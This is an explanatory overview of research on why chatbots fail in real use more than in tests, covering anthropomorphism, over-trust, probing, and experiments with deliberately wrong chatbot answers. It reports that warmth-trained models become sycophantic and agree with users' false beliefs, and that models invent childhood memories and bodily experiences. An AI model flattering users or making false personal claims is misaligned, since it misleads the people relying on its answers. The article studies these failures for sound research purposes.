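# How anthropomorphism, over-trust and deliberate probing cause chatbot failures that tests miss

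## What counts as a failure, and how a user can cause one

A large language model is a program that developers train on text to produce text in reply. These models often do better in controlled tests than when people use them for the same purpose. One reason may be that users treat the chatbot as a person, accept a fluent answer without checking it, or deliberately try to make it fail. Whatever their attitude to the chatbot, users may also leave out an important fact or disregard good advice, and the product they use may differ from the model that testers examined.

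### What a test measures

Most people use a model through a chatbot, a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that runs on a website or in an app. The company that runs the product adds a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's message), web search and a memory of earlier chats. Testers mostly work without these additions, connecting to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send text to another and collect the reply.

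A benchmark is a published set of questions or tasks that testers use to score and compare models. According to *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), each item in a static benchmark has a fixed input and a single reference answer. A medical item, for example, may give a patient's age, symptoms and history in one paragraph, and a grading program then checks the model's reply against the reference answer. Somebody has already decided what the model needs to know, and nobody has to act on the reply. In ordinary use, a person chooses what to mention, reads the reply, perhaps asks again, and then decides whether to act on it.

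Testers have good reasons to leave the user out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluators, includes comparability and external validity among its design principles. For comparability, testers should apply the same scoring criteria and graders to every model. External validity means that test results hold in the real world, but the guidance recommends realistic conditions only "as far as is practical". The two principles compete because real users introduce variation that makes models harder to compare. Human uplift studies, which the guidance does not cover, include users and measure whether a system helps them do a task better than an alternative such as an internet search.

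*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmark design, found a rise in new benchmarks that require interaction. Even a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks can include it. Asuka-Bench sets 50 web-development tasks but lets the model revise its work after feedback from an evaluation in a browser, though this is still quite different from a conversation with a worried person describing a rash.

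### Failure and the evaluation gap

In practical use, a failure is a bad outcome that the model and the user produce together. A correct answer can therefore end in failure if the reader misunderstands it, while a wrong answer that the reader catches and corrects does not. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) studies 695 incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that act for a user. In it, Wang, Zhu and colleagues similarly define failure as a breakdown between a person and an agent that has negative consequences for the people using or encountering the agent. They observe that safety benchmarks for agents fix the user's role, so the tests never vary what the user knew or whether the user could have stopped the agent.

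Where a question has a right answer, the evaluation gap is a subtraction:

evaluation gap = accuracy in the test − accuracy in use

Accuracy in use counts the right decisions that people end up making, rather than the right replies on their screens.

In an invented example, a model answers 95% of complete medical questions correctly, and 1,000 people bring it medical problems. 600 people describe their problem fully, and 570 of them get a correct answer. The other 400 leave out something important, and only 200 of them get a correct answer, for a total of 770. Four in five of the people with a correct answer act on it (616), and the rest decide wrongly. Of the 230 people with a wrong answer, one in ten notices and finds the right course (23). In total, 639 people decide rightly, so accuracy in use is 63.9%, which is 31.1 percentage points below the same model's accuracy on complete questions.

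Let *a* be the share of answers in use that are correct, *u* the share of correct answers that people adopt, and *r* the share of wrong answers that they catch and put right. Then:

accuracy in use = *a* × *u* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Changing one assumption at a time shows where the losses come from.

| Change to the example | Correct answers | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 639 |
| Everyone describes the problem fully | 950 | 765 |
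| Everyone acts on a correct answer | 770 | 793 |
| People catch and correct half of the wrong answers | 770 | 731 |
| All three changes above at once | 950 | 975 |
| Everyone does whatever the chatbot advises | 770 | 770 |

In the last row, people who believe everything make right decisions exactly as often as the chatbot gives them right answers, which in this example is more often than the mixed crowd does. Over-trust alone therefore cannot make people less accurate than the model is on the questions they asked. It does harm when the model's accuracy has already dropped because the question was incomplete or outside what the model does well, and when people would have decided better alone.

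Made separately, the three improvements add 126, 154 and 92 decisions, a total of 372, but made together they add only 336. The share of a gap attributed to one cause therefore depends partly on which causes the analyst removes first. These figures are made up, but large gaps do occur. In an Oxford medical trial, members of the public using a model did far worse than the model alone.

### From the user's behaviour to the failure

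Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to a chatbot, such as feelings, intentions or a sense of its own certainty. People can do this without believing that the chatbot is human. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes it as an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise. Because the chatbot replies in conversational language, users fall into the habits of conversation, which affect what they say and how they read the replies.

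One such habit is to assume that the listener shares the speaker's view of the situation. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, showed 327 German-speaking students recorded exchanges with ChatGPT's voice function. In one exchange, a student asks how long the cafeteria is open, goes there because of the answer, and later thanks the chatbot. She gets lunch in one version and finds the doors locked in the other. The chatbot has no way of knowing which happened, and the voice that reads her thanks is neutral. Across six such scenarios, participants judged that the chatbot would take the remark as sarcastic in 35.8% of cases where things had gone badly, against 1.42% where they had gone well. A user who expects a chatbot to infer what only the user knows has little reason to state it.

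The study shows that users project their own knowledge onto the chatbot, but it doesn't establish that they do so because the chatbot seems human. People make the same mistake about one another, and the study had no comparison group judging a human listener. The effect was also smaller when participants had to choose the chatbot's next reply, with only 17.7% of choices in the bad-outcome versions fitting a sarcastic reading.

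Users may also disclose more, rather than less. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people revealed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. It adds that some people may confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them. Disclosing more is a privacy risk, but it may also give the chatbot a fact it needs to answer correctly. Evidence is needed to determine which effect on accuracy is larger.

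Tone can also mislead users. A patient can learn something about a diagnosis from a doctor's hesitation, but a chatbot's phrasing is a much poorer guide. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. Readers tend to take an unhedged statement as a confident one, which worsens their calibration, the match between how sure they are and how often such answers are right.

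Over-trust means relying on an answer more than its chance of being right justifies. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior; a hurried user may rely on an answer without trusting it much. A reader who takes polished writing as a sign of accuracy skips the check that would have caught the error. Many people also skip it because checking takes time and effort. Over-trust can begin before the answer, when someone gives the chatbot a task it does badly.

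Agreement with a chatbot is weak evidence of any of this, because the person may already have held the same view. Some experimenters therefore record people's answers before and after the advice and count how often they switch.

Deliberate probing causes failures through the inputs a prober picks. A benchmark score is an average over questions chosen to represent a subject. If a model is right 95% of the time, an ordinary user meets the other 5% of questions by accident, but a prober searches for them. Probers may be curious, doing research or intending harm, and they can keep trying until something works and keep whatever does. The average score is therefore a poor guide to how the model will perform under probing.

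Probing has little effect on an average over all users. If one conversation in a hundred is a probe and the model fails half of those, overall accuracy falls from 95% by less than half a percentage point. Probing is more likely to explain rare, spectacular failures than the poor results that thousands of ordinary people get. The subtraction also suits probing badly, because a prober who gets a shop's chatbot to insult the shop has got what they wanted, and the bad outcome falls on the company or a third party. For probing, counting the replies that break the rules is more informative than counting right decisions.

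Anthropomorphism and over-trust can reinforce each other in a single conversation. For example, a user with chest pain might mention it to a chatbot as they would to a friend, expect it to ask about anything important, feel reassured by its calm tone, and not call a doctor. Probers, by contrast, start from distrust and read each reply for flaws. They may plead with a chatbot or flatter it, but they can do so as a tactic, without believing it has a mind. A successful probe can still lead to over-trust if its output reaches someone else who believes it.

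### Explanations that do not depend on misplaced trust

A user's lack of knowledge is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from anthropomorphism, because both can produce the same transcript. A patient may omit a symptom because the chatbot felt like a listener who would ask about it, or because they didn't know it mattered, in which case they would have left it off a paper form too. Only a comparison can distinguish the two, for instance between what people tell a chatbot and what they write on the form.

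Under-use, the failure to adopt a correct answer, is the opposite of over-trust, and research on automation has long treated the two as a pair. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), as summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), call excessive reliance misuse and insufficient reliance disuse. They also use the term abuse for cases where designers deploy automation beyond what users can effectively monitor, so a failure at the user's end may have begun with the designer. Misuse and disuse can coexist in one group of people, as in the invented example, where 154 people ignore good advice and 207 are left with bad advice they did not correct. To detect both, a study has to record which of the chatbot's answers were right as well as how often people agreed with it.

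The system itself may differ between test and use. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven chatbot systems and to the closest matching models over the API. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher over the API. The prompts came from benchmarks and a scoring program graded the replies, so user misjudgement cannot explain the difference. Companies generally do not reveal exactly which version of a model their app uses, so some of the difference may come from comparing slightly different models. Conversation length may also make tests differ from use. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) warns that single-exchange tests may not reliably predict how a model behaves over a whole conversation.

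A test score can itself be wrong. If the questions were in the model's training data, the score is too high, which creates a gap that no user caused. Conversely, NAAIMES cautions that evaluators who make too little effort to draw out a model's abilities will underestimate them. The measured gap is then too small, and may even be negative.

### Where the idea came from

People have suspected that users supply what the machine lacks for as long as chatbots have existed. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that searched a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged it by rule. It needed to match only "you" and "me" in "It seems that you hate me" to return "What makes you think I hate you". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the program the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about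 the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker supplies this assumption, along with the knowledge and insight they credit to the program.

Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no figures. He thought the illusion would break down once the replies needed too many excuses. He also called for research into the credibility of machine output, because people were coming to base important decisions on it.

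In the 1990s, researchers in the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) school argued that people apply social rules to computers. Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, asked whether people do so consciously. They varied whether a health website had a human-like agent and how interactive it was, and found evidence of "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which people judged the site in human terms without sincerely believing it was human. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) describe the findings on this question as mixed. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original 1990s experiment and found that people no longer treat desktop computers as human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only for emerging technology, in which case the habits people bring to chatbots today may fade.

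The idea that anthropomorphism leads people to over-trust language models began as a prediction. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wrote that users who see a chatbot as human-like may overestimate its competence and rely on it where that is unsafe. They classed this risk as anticipated rather than observed, and wrote that further analysis was needed to establish how likely it was and in what circumstances. In support, they cited Kim and Sundar as having studied human-like chatbots, although that experiment used a website. They also called research on how people interact with powerful language systems sparse. In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues still reported a general lack of empirical evidence on over-reliance, which they attributed partly to a lack of good ways to measure it.

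## Surveys and experiments on treating chatbots as people

In 2026, about 17% of Americans believed that some existing AI is sentient, meaning able to have feelings, compared with 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The difference is within the margin of error. The Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) summarizes the nonprofit's surveys of nationally representative US samples in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. More people saw AI as having emotions and feelings in 2023, after the best-known chatbots had launched, than in 2021, but by 2026 this had fallen back to its 2021 level.

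This rise and fall fits Heyselaar's view that people treat a technology as human only while it is new. The support is weak, though, because Heyselaar studied how people behave towards computers, while the institute asked what people believe.

### What a survey answer can show

Some survey questions can be mistaken for measures of whether people believe machines have minds. In 2026, 64% of the institute's respondents said that sentient AIs deserve respect, down from 75% in 2021. A person can agree with that while thinking that no sentient AI exists.

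Fewer people use chatbots for company than the attention to the subject might suggest. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. According to The Next Web, 10% used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

More people worry about how much they rely on chatbots. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week. Among users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% had ever felt manipulated. Belief in a sentient machine cannot explain all of the over-dependence, because even if everyone who held that belief were a weekly user who felt over-dependent, they would make up only about 26% of weekly users (17 out of 65). Feeling dependent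 is also different from over-trust, since someone can depend heavily on a chatbot that is usually right.

People can treat a machine as human without believing it is human, and they can also be convinced that a chatbot is conscious and still check its arithmetic. Gleick recounts in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* how the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, what it was like to be Claude. The reply left open whether it had any inner life. After showing it a novel he was writing, Dawkins told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

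Dawkins keeps up with the philosophical literature on consciousness, so his case fits Ibrahim and Cheng's view that expertise does not prevent anthropomorphism. His case doesn't show whether he would accept a wrong answer from Claude about, say, a drug dose. Researchers have to observe what people do with a chatbot's replies to learn that.

### How the replies invite it

Chatbots write in the first person, sympathise with users and sometimes mention experiences they cannot have had. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tracked 14 such behaviours in four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. They sorted the behaviours into claims of personhood (including the use of "I"), claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building, such as showing empathy.

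The team wrote 120 opening questions, for example about what the chatbot had liked to do as a child. They adapted each one to eight scenarios covering friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning, which gave 960 openings. A second model, instructed to play a human user, then kept each conversation going for five turns. Three more models labelled the replies, and for most behaviours the team required two of the three to agree.

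All four models behaved similarly. Each used first-person pronouns and validated the user in more than half of its messages. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching, where users are also most likely to say something personal.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns two to five, so a test that grades only the first reply would have missed them. A longer test catches more partly because it includes more replies, so this result alone does not prove that a behaviour becomes more likely as a conversation goes on. If a model had a constant 10% chance of inventing a childhood memory in each reply, 41% of five-turn conversations would contain an invented memory, and in about three quarters of those it would first appear after the opening reply.

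Comparing each reply with the next gives better evidence of a build-up. A reply was more likely to contain a human-like behaviour if the previous reply had one, and the link was strongest for the rarer claims about inner states and bodies. A plausible reason is that a model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier words, so a memory it invents in turn two becomes part of the input for turn three. Topic may explain part of the link, because a chat about friendship invites such replies throughout. The team also chose openings to draw out human-like answers, so their counts do not measure how often these behaviours occur in everyday use.

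To test whether the behaviours affect people, the team had 1,101 adults talk with Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. They randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to act more like a human or one instructed to act less like one. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, participants gave the more human-like version an average of 4 and the other 3.25. The team's statistics imply that a random user of the more human-like version would give a higher rating than a random user of the other about 70% of the time.

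Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and a program estimated whether a human or a non-human pronoun would better replace each mention of it. Human pronouns were typically about four times as likely as non-human ones for the human-like version, and three times as likely for the plainer one. More people wrote about the chatbot as they would about a person than one would expect from the 17% in the opinion survey. Some of this may be due to grammar, however, because anyone recounting a conversation needs verbs such as "suggested" and "asked", which usually have human subjects.

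The experiment measured how human the chatbot seemed, and did not test whether participants believed false statements from it.

### Conversational style and false health claims

In *Chat but Verify*, a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Liao and Sundar tested whether people find misinformation more credible when a chatbot is more conversational. They registered their plan in advance and told 477 participants that they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared set and sent it to the chatbot, which replied with misinformation in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Participants who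 received the more conversational replies found the false information more credible.

Liao and Sundar explain this through the negative machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people perceive machines as mechanistic, incapable of subjective judgment and unable to detect emotions as people can. Readers who have this perception in mind are warier of the reply. In their analysis, a conversational style raised trust by keeping the perception from coming to mind. This is a weaker form of anthropomorphism than believing a machine is conscious, because the reader only has to stop thinking about what machines lack.

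The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that style affected credibility. The researchers controlled the style of the replies but only measured the heuristic, so something else about the conversational replies may have changed both the heuristic and the trust. In an earlier conference abstract on the experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the higher trust to a "social presence heuristic", roughly a sense of dealing with another social being. The two explanations could both be true, but the data do not show which mental step leads from style to trust.

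People may have been persuaded by how tailored the replies seemed rather than by their human-likeness. In McVerry's article, Sundar points out that conversational replies seem tailored because they are "hyper-specific to your particular question." A reader may take a tailored answer to be better informed, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The experiment also varied how participants could check the information. One group had no way to check it, and another saw a small icon warning that it might be incorrect. A third group had to click a verification button before continuing. A fourth had the option to click it, and nearly half did. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button.

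People who click an optional button may have been more doubtful from the start. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to use it. Probably fewer than half of users check answers outside the laboratory, since most answers come without a button and checking means searching elsewhere. However, people deciding on their own treatment may take more care than these participants, who were asking a ready-made question for a study.

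Every reply in the experiment was false, so conversational style may have made people worse at spotting errors or more willing to believe anything the chatbot wrote, true or false. Only experiments that include both true and false replies can distinguish these explanations.

Other studies of human-like style measure trust but not errors. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders while they talked to it about stress, a nightmare or leading a team. Participants found the adjustable chatbot more human-like and reported trusting it more. But having control over the chatbot could itself increase trust, and the measure of trust did not depend on whether the advice was good.

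### Intelligence, consciousness and attachment

People may believe a chatbot's false claims because it seems to have a mind or because it seems clever. In *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) suggest that a social and emotional bond with a chatbot may be the strongest obstacle to judging its replies dispassionately. As evidence, they cite findings that people who use companion chatbots more also attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT. They add that the most intensive ChatGPT users were more likely to see it as a friend and had worse psychological and social outcomes. These findings are correlations, and loneliness could produce all of them.

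The team also ran over 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. Since no people took part, the simulations show how a model adapts to paranoid text, but not whether a human user would become more paranoid or whether seeing the chatbot as human would make this worse.

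Dohnány and colleagues concede that direct evidence for the causal claim is limited. They cite a study using a general-knowledge task, in which the chatbot's perceived intelligence predicted changes in people's beliefs better than its perceived consciousness did. If perceived intelligence drives the effect, the problem is closer to misjudging the chatbot's competence than to treating it as a person, and making it sound more mechanical would help little.

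However, the two explanations may both be right. Weidinger and colleagues predicted that a human-like manner would lead users to overestimate what a chatbot can do. If so, human-likeness raises belief by raising perceived intelligence, which would predict belief better because it is the more direct cause. The type of question may also matter. Someone who wants to know the length of a river has little reason to care whether the chatbot is conscious, but someone asking whether to leave a marriage may care a great deal. An experiment could test these two explanations by varying competence and manner independently, for instance by pairing a terse, mechanical style with a record of good answers and a friendly style with a record of poor ones.

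Attachment to a chatbot could make people accept its errors out of something like loyalty, but researchers disagree about whether users become attached in the psychological sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. In attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it in distress, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated from it. Liking a chatbot, using it often or attributing thoughts to it is not enough. The reviewers examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that these did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

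Their review does not pool results statistically or claim to be exhaustive, and the records of the original database search did not survive. It shows that attachment is unproven, not that it does not occur. In the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas argues that attachment theory is the right framework for relationships with AI companions. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes research in which some users grieved when an update changed their AI companion's personality. This grief resembles distress at separation, but it does not show that the users also relied on the companion as a secure base. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, takes a middle position. It traces emotional dependency on AI companions to attachment theory but holds that the evidence does not establish it as a clinical disorder.

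This dispute matters less for the evaluation gap than it might seem. A person can feel real grief when a companion chatbot changes and still doubt its medical advice, and measures of attachment do not show whether that advice was right.

### When warmth changes the answer

A friendly manner can also come with worse answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer and then tested their accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be more empathetic and validating without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned the models (continued training them) on this small, specialised set of replies. The models were GPT-4o and four with downloadable weights, ranging from a small Llama model to one about nine times its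 size.

The original models answered wrongly between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical knowledge, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points.

The researchers then added personal remarks to the questions. The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed deference or admiration towards the model. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. Warmth training also increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. When a user stated a wrong belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

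Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style, so the team also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning itself is unlikely to explain the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in error rate to 6.99 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

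The average of 7.43 points is a better guide to the typical effect than the larger figures in circulation. In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues give increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, and in the university's announcement Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate". These larger figures are best read as results for the worst-affected combinations of model and question. The claim has become more cautious since the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). For *Nature*, they changed "makes" in the title to "can".

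Whether standard benchmarks would reveal the problem depends on which ones a developer runs. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who relied on these tests would have seen little wrong with most of the models. But the four tests that did reveal the loss are also popular public benchmarks, and most of the damage appeared on their ordinary questions, with no emotional remarks added. A developer using only those ordinary questions would still have missed the further loss when users were sad or stated a wrong belief.

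No users took part in the accuracy tests, so misplaced trust cannot explain the extra errors. The size of the effect in commercial chatbots is also unclear. Companies may use more sophisticated training than the researchers did, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that messages combining personal disclosure, emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice. They think models might be trained on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but nobody has yet shown that this preserves both warmth and honesty.

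### Three effects on the same decision

Discussions of friendly chatbots often merge three effects: a human-like style raises trust, trust makes people more likely to accept errors, and warmth training makes chatbots produce more errors. In the formula for accuracy in use, warmth training lowers *a*, the share of answers that are correct. Greater trust lowers *r*, the share of wrong answers that people catch and fix, but it may also raise *u*, the share of correct answers that they adopt.

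The invented example of 1,000 people with medical problems can show how these effects combine. Suppose greater trust leads 90% of people, instead of 80%, to act on a correct answer, but nobody now catches a wrong one. Suppose also that warmth training turns 70 correct answers into wrong ones, which is close to the average rise in errors Ibrahim and colleagues measured.

| Change to the example | Correct answers | Right decisions | People left with an uncorrected wrong answer |
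|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 639 | 207 |
| Greater trust only | 770 | 693 | 230 |
| Warmth training only | 700 | 590 | 270 |
| Both | 700 | 630 | 300 |

With both changes, right decisions fall by only nine, but the number of people left with an uncorrected wrong answer rises by almost half. The drop in right decisions is small because fewer people now ignore good advice. An experimenter who compared a warm chatbot with a plain one and counted only right decisions could therefore conclude that warmth made almost no difference. To separate the effects, the experimenter would have to score the replies as well as the decisions, and compare warm and plain replies that contain the same facts.

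## Experiments in which the chatbot's answer is wrong

Several research teams have tested whether people notice a chatbot's mistakes by making it give wrong answers and counting how often people adopted them. Liao and Sundar did this with health claims, but all of their chatbot's replies were false. Most later experiments also include right answers or a group working without a chatbot, so they can measure how much worse people do when the chatbot is wrong.

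### Errors assigned at random

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people made a total of 9,593 attempts at questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

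In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o on the survey page as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

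Some coverage presents the second figure as the general rate. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. That figure comes from the first experiment, in which nobody had a time limit, earned money for a right answer or learned whether they had got it right. When Shaw and Nave pooled all their data, people followed the wrong answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1% of the time. The pooled rate is lower partly because it includes a group with pay and feedback, who followed 57.9% of wrong answers. People in the second experiment, which tested a 30-second limit, also followed wrong answers slightly less often than those in the first, at 72% to 75%.

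Both rates cover only the questions on which people opened the chat. In the first experiment, people followed GPT-4o's wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions for which one was available.

Some of the people who followed the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, because the planted error was the one people tend to make anyway. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is 14.3 percentage points lower than people working alone. If that whole drop came from the questions on which people opened the chat, every 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer meant about 27 fewer correct answers from participants. That is a serious effect, but only a third of what the 80% figure suggests.

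In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious of all of them. Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so their results do not show which of the two helped.

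Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0% in the first experiment. Some of this increase was justified, because their accuracy also rose, from about 46% to about 51% across questions the chatbot got right and wrong. Their confidence still exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence in each answer, they were about as confident after a wrong answer from GPT-4o as after a right one.

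### The disappearance of "I don't know"

People in those experiments had to give an answer, but in ordinary life they can also say they don't know. In Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 3,132 people across five experiments were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

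The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, because a model trained on online text is likely to invent them. They also used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time. People who defer to a chatbot that is usually right may simply be dividing the work sensibly, and the researchers wanted to rule out this explanation by making sure that deferring would not help.

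In the first experiment (1a), people could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so from the second experiment (1b) onwards the researchers showed wrong answers it had produced earlier. In the last experiment (4), the advice appeared automatically. "With money" in the table means people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

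| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | Answered correctly, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 1b | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 2, no money | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2, with money | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3, with money | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4, with money | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

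People with access to the chatbot attempted more questions and got fewer right, so it must have led some of them away from answers they knew or could have guessed. Their confidence, which the researchers measured only in experiment 2, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, but that access to the chatbot would weaken this effect. The data did not support the prediction. In experiment 3, where a reminder of the payment appeared with every question, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without the chatbot and by 6 points with it. That 3-point difference could be due to chance. Money also led people to consult the chatbot less, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27.

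Even so, people kept following the chatbot when doing so could lose them money. With money at stake in experiment 3, people without the chatbot lost about half a cent per question on average, because their right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out. People with it lost about 6 cents per question, so they would have done better to leave all six questions blank.

The headline version of these results combines different experiments. The Next Web reports a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, which comes from experiment 1b, alongside a rise in confidence from experiment 2. In experiment 2, only 17% of answers without the chatbot were "I don't know", and the researchers suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess. The effect was in the same direction every time, but its size depended on how willing people were to admit ignorance without the chatbot.

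### Whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant

People who use the same chatbot regularly might learn to distrust it if it keeps failing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments). The adviser had hidden instructions that specified which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

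The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. In the fifth and last, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows the share of participants who then switched to the assistant's side.

| Last question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
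| One the person was unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person was surest of, and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person was surest of, and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make people less likely to follow the assistant. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so it does not show that people preferred the bad assistant. With feedback, people learned to rely less on the bad assistant, but only partly. On questions people were unsure of, 61% followed the assistant after it had made four errors. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so people were still giving the assistant's answers some weight.

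People had high trust in the assistant from the first conversation and lost it only when they learned that the assistant had been wrong. The researchers had expected trust to start low and grow as the assistant earned it. Outside the laboratory, people usually ask about things they don't know, so they may not notice a wrong answer. Someone who takes bad advice about a diet or a career may not learn for years that it was bad, and may never know whether it caused a poor outcome.

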